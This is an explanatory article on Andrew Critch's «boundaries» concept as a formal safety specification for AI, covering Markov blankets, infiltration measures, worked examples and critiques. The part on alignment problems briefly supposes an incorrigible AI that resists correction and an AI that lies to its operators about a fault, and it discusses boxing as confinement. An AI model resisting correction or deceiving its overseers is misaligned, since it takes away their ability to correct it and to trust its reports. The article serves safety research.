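# Agent boundaries as formal safety specifications for AI

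## Formal safety specifications and the idea of a boundary

A formal safety specification is a mathematical condition that an AI system must provably meet before people rely on it. Since 2022, a small group of researchers has explored one possible condition, that the system must not violate the boundaries of people and other living things. A boundary here is roughly whatever separates the inside of a system from its surroundings. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, proposed the concept, and David Dalrymple (known online as "davidad") built it into a plan for safe AI.

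The idea of a boundary addresses the problem of defining "safe" in terms a proof can use, which has to be done before anything can be proved. This requires a world model, a mathematical description of how the relevant part of the world can change over time. Ink & Switch, a research lab that publishes a technical notebook for Dalrymple's later research programme, starts from the view that formal guarantees begin as a modelling problem.

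Suppose an AI system drives a cart along a corridor of five squares, and a person is standing on the fifth. The cart starts on square 1. Each second it moves forward one square with probability 0.9 and otherwise stays put. This description is a tiny world model. A trajectory is one possible course of events in the model, such as 1, 2, 2, 3, 4. A safety specification is a precise condition on trajectories or their probabilities. For example, it could require that the cart have less than a one in a thousand chance of reaching square 5 within four seconds.

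The cart fails because the probability that it makes the four necessary moves in a row is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.66. With a controller that brakes from square 3 onward, the cart passes. The brakes slip one second in a hundred, letting the cart roll forward a square, so the probability falls to 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about 0.00008. This proof applies only to the model, so it remains valid even if the person walks forward to square 4, where the cart may still hit them.

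Industrial systems like the notebook's worked examples, a gas supply chain, a truck fleet and a semiconductor fab, are fairly similar to the corridor because engineers can list most of the failures they fear. For an AI system that acts across a whole society, we can't point to one state as the failure, as we can with square 5 in the corridor.

### The proposed shortcut

One response would be to specify everything that people care about. The most ambitious version is called coherent extrapolated volition, which is what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought for longer. Nobody can write that down as a condition on trajectories. Lakin (2023), in *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality*, grants that it would be the ideal target for the first artificial general intelligence, but proposes boundaries as a stopgap, a "minimum viable product" of morality for the first systems. Chris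 Lakin has since organised much of the work on boundaries.

Dalrymple had made the same comparison in a January 2023 comment. At the time, Dalrymple's favourite target for AI was defending the boundaries of existing sentient beings, which Dalrymple considered less ambitious and idiosyncratic than "human values". Dalrymple also preferred it to corrigibility, an AI's acceptance of correction from its makers, which seemed to Dalrymple like passing the buck.

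The fullest statement of the shortcut is a dialogue, Lakin and davidad (2024), in *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*. Lakin set out four claims there and Dalrymple accepted all of them, the opening one "to first order":

- The boundaries in question are those of moral patients, meaning beings whose interests count. These are chiefly humans, to some degree animals and plants, and perhaps nations and institutions.
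- If people could locate the important boundaries in the world and then somehow protect them, they would have much of what "safety" ought to mean.
- This might actually be feasible.
- It would not be enough. Clean air and clean water, for example, do not obviously lie within anyone's boundary, so they would need specifications of their own, along with what Lakin hoped would be a short list of other things.

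Neither of them offered boundaries as a complete account of safety, and how much work the shortcut saves depends on how short that extra list turns out to be.

### What counts as a boundary

Critch's usual examples of boundaries are a cell membrane, a person's skin, a fence around a family's yard, a digital firewall around a local network, a national border, and, less tangibly, the separation between two social groups that have long kept apart. In a short definition from March 2023, reproduced in Lakin's *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023), Critch says these examples share an "approximate causal separation of regions" in a physical or abstract space. What happens on one side mostly affects the other side through the boundary. Critch adds that an arbitrary constraint or social norm does not qualify as a boundary.

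Some of the examples fit that warning better than others. Skin separates a body from the air whatever anyone thinks about it, whereas a border does so largely because people and governments treat it as one, and its position is a matter of history. Evan Miyazono, who helped Lakin run the later workshops, argued in a comment on Lakin and davidad's dialogue that property and the sovereignty of towns depend on local law and custom, so somebody has to choose among several possible boundaries. Miyazono saw this as an advantage because developers could fit an AI system to the boundaries that the law already protects. But relying on law and custom gives up some of the objectivity that made boundaries attractive compared with "human values", so the case for the shortcut is strongest for cells and bodies.

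Critch formalizes "causal separation" using conditional independence, a concept from probability theory. Suppose Ann flips a fair coin in one room, writes the result on a card and pushes the card under the door of another room, where Ben copies it into a notebook. The coin and the notebook always agree, so each is evidence about the other. But someone who has read the card learns nothing more about the notebook by looking at the coin, so the coin and the notebook are conditionally independent given the card.

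A Markov blanket is the same idea on a larger scale. It is a set of variables that, once known, makes what lies inside statistically independent of what lies outside. If everything that passes between Ben's room and the rest of the building goes under the door, a full record of that traffic is a Markov blanket for the room. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (Lakin, 2023) applies this to a living person. It starts with two chains of cause and effect, one for the human and one for the environment. In each chain, the state at one moment influences the state at the next. The boundary lies between the chains, with skin, senses and muscles serving the same role as Ben's door.

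Strictly, a Markov blanket is defined for the variables of a model, so the claim that a given physical body has one needs a separate argument.

Real boundaries also leak, so a yes-or-no test of independence is too crude. Conditional mutual information measures the size of the leak. For a coin X, a notebook Y and a card Z it is

I(X; Y | Z) = H(X | Z) − H(X | Y, Z),

where H stands for the uncertainty that remains about X, in bits, once the variables after the bar are known. A fair coin that nobody has looked at carries one bit of uncertainty. When Ann writes the result on the card, the card removes all of it, the notebook has nothing to add, and the conditional mutual information is zero. Suppose instead that Ann sends a blank card and Ben peeks at the coin through the keyhole. The card now leaves one full bit of uncertainty and the notebook removes it, so the answer is 1 bit, all of which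 reached Ben without going under the door. If Ben peeks only half the time and otherwise writes down a random guess, the notebook matches the coin three times in four and the figure is about 0.19 bits.

Critch (2022) uses this quantity in *«Boundaries», Part 3a* to describe how well a boundary holds. It measures information but doesn't measure harm, since a kind word and a threat might bring in the same number of bits. A boundary crossing, which is any passage through a boundary, therefore needs to be distinguished from a boundary violation, which is a crossing that the specification forbids.

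### From Critch's posts to Safeguarded AI

Critch introduced the idea in a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, beginning on 26 July 2022 with *«Boundaries», Part 1*, which calls boundaries "a key missing concept from utility theory". The index page of the *«Boundaries» Sequence* outlines a path from a gap in the foundations of game theory, through problems Critch saw in the effective altruism movement, to gaps in approaches to AI alignment and finally to existential risk. A post on social systems followed in August and the formal definition in October. In December Critch applied the concept to several known alignment problems, including corrigibility and the confinement of an AI system to a "box". That post treats boundaries as more fundamental than preferences. Critch avoids writing that humans prefer to have some boundary respected, because he sees boundaries as probably the better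 concept for a good working relationship between people and AI.

Dalrymple's *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* appeared in the same month. One of its four hypotheses is that a feasible, human-understandable list of prohibitions would make existential safety highly probable. Dalrymple was optimistic about this largely because Critch and Scott Garrabrant, a researcher on the mathematical foundations of agency, had made progress on boundaries.

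By May 2023 there was enough writing on boundaries for Lakin to compile it and call the field "a booming subtopic". The writing also extends to computer security, through Mark Miller's work on systems in which each process holds only the permissions it needs. Lakin explains an agent's boundary in terms of permissions too. Only you can observe your own experience, which resembles a read permission, and only you can control your actions, which resembles a write permission.

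Two small-budget workshops followed in 2024. On the funding site Manifund, Lakin (2023) recorded $5,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund and then $40,000 from the blogger Scott Alexander's grants programme. The Conceptual Boundaries Workshop was held from 10 to 12 February to work out what one might want boundaries for. In a newsletter also titled *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, Lakin lists thirteen attendees, including Critch, Garrabrant and Dalrymple. Dalrymple had already asked Lakin to plan a larger meeting to develop the mathematics. This Mathematical Boundaries Workshop took place in Berkeley in April. Many category theorists (mathematicians who study how structures compose) attended, but Dalrymple could not.

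The April meeting did not settle on a definition of a boundary. Topos Institute's *Ontological Commitments for Boundaries* (2024), a participant's report, explains why. Nathaniel Virgo gave a talk on the good regulator theorem, a result in control theory that a good controller of a system must in some sense model that system. Afterwards, a few people listed every key word and symbol from the talk so they could go through it slowly, and discovered that each of them was silently translating the symbols into a different branch of mathematics. The participant had expected to argue about "boundary" and "boundary violation", but the group ended up negotiating what "system" and "dynamics" meant.

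The report recommends that organisers settle the basic vocabulary before the next workshop, and it offers a candidate from category theory. Each system has an interface of some type, an interaction is a way of joining interfaces, and systems that interact form a new, composite system. This scheme leaves undefined the state space, time, and what it means to be part of a system, all of which Critch's definition of a boundary assumes. The trouble in Berkeley therefore went beyond manners, because the existing definition relies on concepts that specialists in the area did not yet share.

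A more modest result was to distinguish two things that people call boundaries. One is the edge that separates an agent's body from its environment. The other is the limit of the conditions in which the agent does well, which may be better called a "margin" or "viability regime". For example, a fever can push a person past the second boundary while their skin, the first, stays intact.

Safeguarded AI, Dalrymple's programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), opened for applications during the April workshop. It aims to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that uses scientific world models and mathematical proofs to understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents, with quantitative guarantees like those for nuclear power and passenger aviation. By August 2025 it was paying for a meeting of 50 category theorists and software engineers in Bristol. *Safeguarded AI Meeting*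 (Baez, 2025) puts the programme's funding at £59 million. The programme kept the demand for formal specifications of harm, but its published theses do not use the boundary concept.

### What each researcher wanted from the concept

People have struggled to agree on a definition of a boundary partly because they wanted the concept for different purposes. Dalrymple's purpose is the closest to ordinary safety engineering. In the dialogue with Lakin, Dalrymple says the ultimate goal is to formalise injunctions against doing harm, against disrespecting autonomy and, "at the most ambitious", against excluding humans from cooperation. This three-part division comes from the moral philosopher Garrett Cullity.

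Lakin could see how boundaries might help with harm and autonomy but asked about cooperation. Dalrymple, who admitted to not having thought much about it, answered that an AI system could use boundaries to pick out the humans in its world model and then treat them as players in a cooperative game, even if it could predict them well enough to treat them as part of the environment. Lakin had been thinking along similar lines and added that other people are sovereign, from one's own point of view, only to the extent that one lacks information about what goes on inside them. Given a detailed brain scan and the means to simulate it, "the boundaries abstraction falls apart". If that is right, a definition that depends on what an observer knows would protect people least from the most capable systems, so an injunction would have to hold however much the AI system knows.

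According to Lakin and Dalrymple, Garrabrant's interest is further from ethics. He is interested in how boundaries anywhere in the world keep causes local and make events predictable, and only incidentally in the boundaries around people. He also wants a definition that does not presuppose time. The existing definition assumes a single clock that ticks in discrete steps for the whole universe, which Dalrymple also calls "clearly inadequate". Dalrymple would replace the clock with a partial order that records which events can influence which, and thought this might be enough for writing injunctions. Garrabrant's approach would be more fundamental and harder to work out.

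Critch is looking for norms of cooperation. Part 3a hypothesizes that when living systems of almost any sort form colonies, standard protocols for respecting boundaries tend to emerge among them, because parties with little in common can more easily agree on preferences they can all state in the same terms, such as causation and mutual information. Critch labels this as speculation and suspects that "there's a theorem here", but does not prove one in the post. Dalrymple's injunctions don't depend on the hypothesis. They need only a usable definition of a violation and an AI system that stays within the rules. Dalrymple still told Lakin that Critch's boundary protocols would be "strictly superior" to injunctions alone if somebody could supply the mathematical details. Dalrymple did not see how to do that, so the part of Critch's work available to build on was the definition of the boundary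 itself.

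## Critch's definition of a boundary as a directed Markov blanket

The definition that Critch gave in *«Boundaries», Part 3a* in October 2022 is a definition of a living system, and the boundary is one component of it. A living system is:

- (a) a part of the world, with
- (b) a boundary that approximately separates its inside, causally, from everything else, where
- (c) some features of the boundary carry influence outward and others carry it inward, and
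- (d) the inside and the boundary together make decisions that keep all four conditions true.

Critch deliberately makes condition (d) refer to itself. Systems that act to continue existing tend to last longer, so they are more common.

### The world in four pieces

For condition (a), Critch treats the world as a Markov chain, a process in which the future depends on the past only through the present. W is the complete state of the world at one moment. A transition function gives the probability of each possible next state, and a starting distribution gives the probability of each possible first state. Together they determine the probability of every history. Critch knowingly ignores relativity by using a single clock, which Dalrymple found inadequate, and ignores quantum mechanics by using probabilities. Critch doesn't think these simplifications make the concept useless, although moving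 bodies raise a further objection.

The state W then splits into four variables. For a person, they might be:

- **V**, the viscera: the organs, the brain and whatever goes on in them.
- **A**, the active boundary: features that the viscera mainly control, such as the muscles of the hands and throat.
- **P**, the passive boundary: features that the environment mainly controls, such as the retinas and eardrums.
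- **E**, the environment: everything else.

Every world state must correspond to exactly one combination of V, A, P and E, so the four pieces cover everything without overlapping. They need not be regions of space. Each piece is a complete state rather than a summary, so V contains far more detail about the person's inside than a doctor could write down.

Conditions (b) and (c) concern the arrows in a causal diagram, where an arrow means that one variable directly influences another at the next time step. There must be no arrow from E to V, from E to A, from V to E, or from V to P. Influence therefore enters only through P and leaves only through A. Lakin gives everyday examples in *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*. Light activates the eyes, which send signals to the brain, but the light doesn't directly set the brain's state. Other people learn what someone thinks from that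 person's words and actions rather than by reading their mind.

Lakin's version does not split the boundary into A and P, which makes the definition easier to explain but weaker. Suppose an electrode in someone's forearm makes their hand close. Critch's version forbids this because the environment is acting directly on A. If the boundary is a single variable that the environment may influence, this influence is allowed.

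Critch calls the whole arrangement an "approximate directed Markov blanket". An ordinary Markov blanket has no direction, since "V is independent of E given the boundary" means the same thing with V and E swapped. Garrabrant had been thinking about boundaries in this symmetric way, and credited the post with showing how important that mistake was.

### Infiltration and exfiltration

Leaks run in both directions. Lakin mentions viruses in the air, which get in whatever a person decides, and brain waves, which spread into the surroundings. Critch therefore applies conditional mutual information once to each direction. With a prime for the next time step, the two measures are

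Infiltration = Agg I(V′, A′ ; E | V, A, P)

Exfiltration = Agg I(P′, E′ ; V | A, P, E)

where Agg combines the values from all time steps into one number.

Suppose an observer knows a person's current inside, actions and perceptions, and wants to predict their inside and actions one step later. Infiltration is the number of bits the observer gains about these by also learning the current state of the environment. Now suppose the observer knows the environment, actions and perceptions, and wants to predict the environment and perceptions one step later. Exfiltration is the number of bits the observer gains by also learning the person's inside. If both are zero, the boundary is perfect. Lakin associates exfiltration with the loss of privacy, and defines a boundary violation as infiltration alone.

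Critch leaves the choice of Agg open and suggests an average, a discounted average or a maximum. The choice makes a large difference for brief events. If one bit infiltrates during a single second of a day, the average over the day is about 0.00001 bits per second, but the maximum is 1 bit. Since most injuries are brief, a specification against injury would probably need the maximum.

Critch's measure closely resembles an older one, *informational closure*, which appears in *The Information Theory of Individuality* (2014). Informational closure is based on I(S′; E | S), the information that the environment adds to a prediction of a system S's next state from its present state. If S consists of V and A, everything a person sees or hears counts against closure. Critch's measure also conditions on P, so it excludes information that arrives through the senses.

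Critch's two measures apply only to a split that someone has already proposed, so they cannot locate a boundary on their own. Some useless splits also get perfect scores. For example, if V is the whole universe and E is empty, nothing can infiltrate V.

### The decision rule

Condition (d) requires a mathematical description of decision-making. Critch uses a decision rule, a function r that takes the current V, A and P and returns probabilities for the next V and A. The rule ignores E, while the world's real transition function uses all four variables, so r will usually be somewhat wrong. It is perfect if, for every combination of values,

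Pr(V′, A′ | V, A, P, E) = r(V′, A′ | V, A, P).

Infiltration must then be zero. E does not appear on the right-hand side, so learning E cannot change any probability on the left. This means that the uncertainty about V′ and A′ is the same with or without E:

H(V′, A′ | V, A, P, E) = H(V′, A′ | V, A, P).

Infiltration at each step is the difference between these two quantities.

We can say something about imperfect rules too. One of Critch's suggestions for measuring a rule's error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average number of bits lost by predicting with r instead of the true probabilities. This error is the sum of two parts, neither of which can be negative:

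error of r = I(V′, A′ ; E | V, A, P) + divergence of r from the best rule that ignores E.

Infiltration is therefore the error that remains with the best possible rule, so if any rule of this type predicts a system well, the system's infiltration must be low.

Critch also wants the rule to keep describing the system over time. He considers a family of rules with adjustable parameters, which could be the weights of a neural network, and adds up a rule's error over a period of time. The total is small only if the boundary holds and the system's choices leave it in a state that the same rule still describes. For example, a rule under which someone walks off a cliff describes them well only until they land. The total can still be small for someone who makes foolish decisions, provided that the decisions are predictable and the person survives them.

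For the other side of the boundary, a situation rule similarly predicts the environment and the perceptions without using V, and it fits exactly when exfiltration is zero. It keeps fitting only while the environment remains hospitable, which Critch offers as a possible definition of having a niche.

Condition (d) does not clearly exclude inanimate objects such as stones. A stone warms and cools through its surface, and the rule "stay as you are, apart from what the surface passes on" describes its inside for centuries. Critch leaves the family of rules open, so this rule may qualify. A safety specification based on this definition would still need somebody to decide whose boundaries matter, or the AI system might protect stones too.

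### An example with two bits

Suppose P is what a person sees and E is the setting of a device that bypasses the eyes and acts directly on the brain. Each second, P and E are independently set to 0 or 1 with equal probability. In the next second, V copies E with probability q and P otherwise. For simplicity, there is no A and V has no memory.

An observer who knows only P should expect V′ to match it, unless the device takes over and E happens to differ from P. This has probability q/2, so the observer's uncertainty is h(q/2), where

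h(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x)

is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability x. Now let the observer learn E as well. Half the time E equals P, and V′ is certain. The other half of the time V′ depends on whether the device takes over, which leaves uncertainty h(q). The average is h(q)/2, so

infiltration = h(q/2) − h(q)/2.

At q = 0.1 this is 0.286 − 0.234, or about 0.052 bits. At q = 0.5 it is about 0.311 bits, and at q = 1, when the device always takes over, it is 1 bit. An observer who could also see when the device took over would get exactly q bits. The measure is lower than q for values between 0 and 1 because an observer without that information often can't tell whether a given V′ came from the eyes or the device.

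Exfiltration works the same way in the other direction. If V and the person's action A are independent fair bits, and a mind-reading device makes E′ copy V with probability q and A otherwise, the same formula applies. If the person has already said aloud everything they think, A determines V and exfiltration is zero.

### Predictable intrusions

Even when the device always determines V (q = 1), infiltration falls as the device's setting, E, becomes more predictable. If E is 1 in 99 seconds out of 100, infiltration falls from 1 bit to h(0.01), about 0.08 bits. If E is always 1, infiltration is zero, although the device controls V completely and the eyes have no effect, because mutual information with a variable that never changes is always zero. Infiltration would therefore be zero for an implant that someone switched on long ago and that has issued the same command ever since.

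This problem is most severe in a deterministic world with a known starting state. Nothing in that world is uncertain, so infiltration is zero whatever agents do to each other.

Correlations can hide an intrusion too. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012) point out in *Quantifying causal influences* that if X is a copy of Z, the conditional mutual information between X and Y given Z is zero, however strongly X influences Y. In the two-bit example, this happens if the device looks out of the same window as the person and writes what it sees into their brain. E then always equals P, so learning E adds no information once P is known.

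Janzing and colleagues also discuss two processes that copy each other's state at every step. Transfer entropy, the usual measure of influence between time series, is zero here because each process's own past already predicts its next state. Infiltration is similar to transfer entropy but conditions only on the present, so it detects the copying if V has no memory. If V remembers its earlier states, infiltration also falls to zero, so a person with a good memory would appear less intruded upon.

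Janzing and colleagues propose cutting the arrow from cause to effect, feeding the cut end an independent copy of the cause drawn from its usual distribution, and measuring how far the resulting probabilities are from the original ones. When the causes are independent, their measure equals conditional mutual information, so the values of 0.052, 0.311 and 1 bit don't change. For the device at the window, with q = 1, their measure gives 1 bit instead of zero, because V′ stops matching P once the arrow is cut. For the device whose setting is always 1, the result is still zero, because the usual distribution contains only 1s and the cut end receives another 1.

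To detect a constant intrusion, we have to ask what would happen if E took values that it never actually takes. One option is to use a wider distribution over E, as in channel capacity, which is the highest mutual information that any distribution over E gives under the same mechanism. Another is to intervene on E directly, as in the average causal effect, which is how much the probability that V′ is 1 changes when we set E to 1 instead of 0. The table gives both measures for the two-bit example, with the distribution for capacity chosen separately for each value of P.

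| Case | Infiltration (bits) | Channel capacity (bits) | Average causal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.1, E a fair bit | 0.052 | 0.055 | 0.1 |
| q = 0.5, E a fair bit | 0.311 | 0.322 | 0.5 |
| q = 1, E a fair bit | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| q = 1, E is 1 in 99% of seconds | 0.081 | 1 | 1 |
| q = 1, E always 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Janzing and colleagues prefer mutual information to capacity because capacity is sensitive to inputs that rarely or never occur and is hard to estimate from sparse data. For a safety specification, this sensitivity looks more like an advantage, since the worst things an AI system could do may never have happened before.

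Both alternatives have drawbacks. Channel capacity measures how exposed a boundary is, not whether an intrusion has occurred, so an unlocked house has the same capacity on the night of a burglary as on any other night. The average causal effect requires a reference value for E that describes the environment without the intrusion, and people may disagree about what that value should be.

Critch's framework allows either, because the transition function covers all world states, including those that never occur. The condition for a perfect decision rule covers them too. The constant device has zero infiltration but fails that condition, because V′ would be different if E were 0. A perfect rule implies zero infiltration, but the converse doesn't hold.

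Critch defines infiltration relative to a given distribution over world histories, so the score also depends on whose probabilities are used. An AI system's own forecasts would be a natural choice for developers. If the system has settled on a plan, though, it is certain about its own part of E, so its intrusions would be predictable under those forecasts and score close to zero. This is a precise version of the worry that boundaries weaken for an observer who knows enough.

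### Influence, resolution and the proper channel

The opposite complaint is that conditional mutual information can be too high. Suppose V′ is 1 exactly when P and E differ. Neither P nor E alone gives any information about V′, but infiltration is 1 bit, because E determines V′ once P is known. *Information Flows?* (2015) argues that measures of this type overestimate information flow in such cases, since the bit comes from P and E jointly rather than from E, but accepts that they may be reasonable measures of influence. A boundary is supposed to limit influence, so this is a smaller problem for Critch than for someone tracing where information came from.

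Continuous quantities such as positions and voltages cause more trouble, because the transfer entropy between them can be infinite. *The problem of infinite information flow* (Bian and Bollt, 2025) studies a process whose next state is determined by its own current state and that of a second process. It proves that the transfer entropy from the second process is infinite if the first process's current state leaves a continuum of possible next states. For example, suppose the two current states are u and v, both between 0 and 1, and the next state is the fractional part of either u + v or 100(u + v). The transfer entropy is infinite in both cases, although less information ought to get through in the second, where knowing u and v to two decimal places gives no useful information about the next state.

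The transitions in Critch's definition can be random, and randomness can make the value finite. But Bian and Bollt show that in one family of examples the finite value depends only on the amount of noise, so it can't distinguish a large leak from a small one. They suggest rounding the numbers to a grid instead. Consider a map that multiplies a uniformly distributed number by d and keeps the fractional part. On a grid of 300 cells, the mutual information between input and output is about 7.2 bits for d = 2 and 4.9 bits for d = 10, which correctly ranks d = 2 as the larger leak. But doubling the number of cells adds one bit to both values. A specification that permits 0.01 bits of infiltration is therefore incomplete unless it also states the grid's resolution.

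Even a good measure of leakage would miss much of what people fear from AI, because lies, threats and manipulative videos reach V through the eyes and ears, which belong to P and are therefore a proper channel. A commenter on Lakin's post objected that it doesn't help much to know that you can only be hijacked through the attack surface and not through some side channel.

Whether a physical injury counts as infiltration can depend on the length of a time step. A bullet at 400 metres per second crosses two millimetres of skin in about five millionths of a second. With steps of one second, the bullet is in E at one step and has damaged V by the next, so it infiltrates. With steps much shorter than the crossing, the bullet first changes the state of the skin, which is part of P, and the damage to V then follows from P, so infiltration could be close to zero. With these shorter steps, the injury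 shows up in condition (d), because the rule that described the person's decisions stops fitting. Critch mentions the length of a time step as a parameter for future work and did not consider it crucial, but a specification that relied on infiltration alone would need a carefully chosen step length.

### Can a boundary split cleanly into actions and perceptions?

In the comments on Part 3a, Garrabrant agreed with most of the post but called the split into active (A) and passive (P) parts wrong. He suggested defining the active part as the smallest part of the boundary that contains all the information flowing from the viscera, and the passive part as the smallest that contains all the information flowing from the environment. Together these would cover the boundary but might overlap.

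Critch replied that the definition depends only on which side *primarily* controls a feature, so A can be a bit passive and P a bit active. Once the boundary is divided into many small features, one could use the Shapley value to assign each one to A or P. The Shapley value is a game-theoretic method for dividing credit among players who produce something together. It gives each player the average of what they add across all the orders in which the players could join.

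Critch didn't say exactly what the credit would be for, so suppose it is for bits of uncertainty removed. Take a feature with 1 bit of uncertainty, such as whether a hand is open or closed. Knowing V alone removes 0.6 bits, knowing E alone removes 0.1, and knowing both removes the whole bit. V removes 0.6 bits if it is learned first and 0.9 if it is learned second, so its share is the average, 0.75. E gets the remaining 0.25, and the feature goes into A.

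Some features don't clearly belong to either A or P. For example, a door might open only if the person inside unlocks it and a visitor pushes it, each with probability one half. The two contributions are symmetric, so the Shapley value gives each side half the credit, and the door belongs equally to A and P.

Garrabrant conceded that he had been responding to an older draft, and that the published description already contained roughly what he wanted. He still thought it especially unrealistic to require that A and P divide the boundary exactly between them, because some parts would seem to be under the control of both sides or of neither. He added that by "wrong" he meant only that he wished the model were slightly different.

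This disagreement matters for the measure because the environment may influence P but not A. If the agent's share of control over a feature falls from 51% to 49%, the same outside influence no longer counts as infiltration. The split is probably reliable for retinas, where one side has nearly all the control. It is least reliable for interactions such as handshakes and conversations, where people constantly act on each other.

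### Cartesian frames and active inference

Critch describes the definition as much like a Cartesian frame extended over time. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, define a frame as a triple (A, E, ·). Here A is the set of acts available to an agent (not an active boundary), E is the set of states of the environment, and the dot is a function that assigns an outcome to each pair. A decision table is a simple case. In one of their examples, a driver chooses between two roads, and the numbers show how much she likes each outcome:

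| | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside road | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The driver can choose either row whatever the weather is. Cartesian frames assume this freedom, so the agent and the environment are separate by construction. Critch's definition allows this separation to fail partly, and measures the failure. It also distinguishes the driver's thoughts from her hands on the wheel, whereas a frame represents only her options. Frames, however, come with a theory of how agents combine. A sales department can be a subagent of a company, and someone who has made a commitment, and so has fewer options, can be a subagent of their earlier self.

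In another post, *boundaries vs frames*, Garrabrant distinguishes dividing up objects from dividing up states. Three light bulbs, each on or off, have eight states together. If one bulb is the agent and the other two are the environment, the agent has two states, the environment has four, and 2 × 4 = 8. Garrabrant usually prefers to start from the states, because a gene, a meme or an algorithm can have an inside and an outside without being a fixed collection of atoms.

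He also treats a thick boundary as the overlap between inside and outside. If the middle bulb belongs to both sides, each side has four states, but the world has eight rather than sixteen because the middle bulb must have the same state on both sides. Once we know that state, the other two bulbs can vary independently. This is the idea of a Markov blanket without the probabilities. Garrabrant connects the two directions of separation with free will, which requires that outside features not control the inside, and privacy, which requires that information stay inside. These are close to what infiltration and exfiltration measure.

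Critch replied that he wanted "boundary" to cover social boundaries as well, which are often hard to describe in terms of particles. He suggested "part" for a division of objects and "factor" for a division of states. Garrabrant agreed, and had never meant his terms to be used beyond the post.

The closest counterpart to Critch's diagram comes from the neuroscientist Karl Friston, whose theory of active inference treats living things as systems that act and perceive to minimise a quantity called free energy. *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (2020) divides a system's world into internal, external, sensory and active states. It leaves out the same four arrows that Critch removes, which run from internal to external states, from external to internal states, from external to active states, and from internal to sensory states. In a bacterium, the sensory states are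 those of the cell's surface and the active states are those of the protein filaments just beneath it.

*The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) describes the division into sensory and active states as the smallest one that allows one-way influence through the blanket while keeping the inside and outside conditionally independent. In its simplest definition, external states influence only sensory states, and internal states influence only active states. This is a condition on the equations that govern the system, so the device that is always set to 1 would break it. But the condition is either true or false, so it doesn't measure the size of a leak.

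After finishing the second draft of Part 3a, Critch found a nearly identical diagram in a 2022 textbook by Thomas Parr, Giovanni Pezzulo and Friston, which encouraged him. He already knew Friston's earlier work, so the similarity is only weak evidence that the division is a natural one. He disagrees with the textbook about what organisms do. He thinks many of them settle for good enough instead of minimising anything, and that assuming they minimise energy leaves out the bargains by which groups save energy for other goals. He also thinks organisms probably exist because they tend to keep themselves working as decision-makers, which is different from minimising surprise.

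### Alignment problems as boundary problems

Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3b*, treats corrigibility as two requirements. The AI system must open its own boundary so that people can shut it down, stop an action or rewrite its code. It must also respect the boundary around people's ability to decide whether to correct it, a requirement that Garrabrant suggested. An incorrigible system defends its boundary too well. Solving corrigibility would mean specifying how and when the system should open its boundary.

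The requirement to leave people's judgement alone is stricter than the formal definition. Critch says the AI system must not mess with a person's perceptions, actions or thoughts. If it lies to its operators about a fault, it interferes with their perceptions and fails the requirement, but infiltration may be zero because the lie arrives through P. Corrigibility in this sense would need a rule about what an AI system may send through P, which the two measures don't provide.

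Critch treats mild optimisation and impact regularisation together. Mild optimisation is the problem of designing an AI system that doesn't optimise more than it has to, which requires a standard for "enough". Impact regularisation penalises side effects, which gives the system a standard for "too much". Critch suggests that "enough" usually means enough to keep some living or life-supporting system functioning, such as enough food for a person, enough money for a business, or enough repairs to a highway that it doesn't damage cars and their passengers. "Too much" often means violating a boundary, such as by invading someone's privacy, moving money out of a company without permission, or destroying a park to build a road.

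This usefully gives both words a meaning that doesn't depend on a list of human preferences, but some examples fit better than others. A person has viscera, perceptions and something like a decision rule. Critch says that the boundary of a park can also be an approximate directed Markov blanket, but it's hard to say what a park perceives or decides. There is also a wide gap between "enough" and "too much". An AI system that covered an uninhabited desert with paperclip factories would be doing far more than enough, possibly without crossing the boundary of any person or company. Critch's "usually" and "often" allow for such cases, but an impact penalty would have to deal with them.

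Part 3b also discusses "boxing", confining an AI system so that it can affect the world only through certain channels. Critch advises defining the box by information flow rather than preferences, because different observers can check a boundary "just by counting bits of mutual information between variables". This works if they agree on the variables, the resolution and the probabilities. In the two-bit example with q = 1, an observer who thinks the device's setting is a coin toss counts 1 bit per second, and an observer who knows the setting is always 1 counts none.

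## Whether a Markov blanket can follow a moving and changing body

Counting the bits that cross a boundary requires variables for the inside and the outside. For a building, each variable can describe a fixed place. People walk around, eat, grow and die, so it is less clear which variables could describe the inside of one person for a whole lifetime.

Abram Demski, who studies the mathematical foundations of agency, argued in *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* (2023) that movement alone is enough to make the approach fail. He credits the argument to Sam Eisenstat and aimed it mainly at Critch. It models the physical world with variables that each describe a small region of space at one moment. A Markov blanket is a set of these variables, and so is whatever it encloses. The model fixes both sets before anything happens, but an agent may or may not move into a given region.

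### A walker on five squares

Suppose a walker starts on the middle square of a row of five and steps left or right each second with equal probability. Before starting, she tosses a coin to choose one of two tunes, which she hums throughout the walk. Each square at each moment is a variable with three possible values: empty, first tune or second tune.

After one second she is on square 2 or 4. After two seconds she is on square 1, 3 or 5, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. If we then draw her boundary around square 3, we miss her half the time. A boundary around squares 1, 3 and 5 always contains her but also includes two empty squares, so no fixed set of squares is certain to contain her and nothing else.

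A Markov blanket depends on the model's probabilities before anyone observes the outcome, so waiting to see which way an agent moves doesn't help us find its boundary. Once we know the contents of every square in the grid, nothing is uncertain and any set of squares is trivially a blanket. According to Demski, Markov blankets work for an agent that stays still or moves predictably, but almost anything we would call an agent changes course in response to what it senses.

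Fixed squares also distort Critch's measure of infiltration, the information that gets inside without passing through the senses. Let V be square 3 and E the other four squares, and leave out the boundary variables for simplicity. After one second, square 3 is empty. One second later, it will be empty with probability 1/2 and will contain each tune with probability 1/4, so the uncertainty about its contents is 1.5 bits. An observer who can also see the other squares knows the tune and is unsure only whether she will step back, so that observer's uncertainty is 1 bit. Infiltration is therefore 0.5 bits, although nobody has done anything to her.

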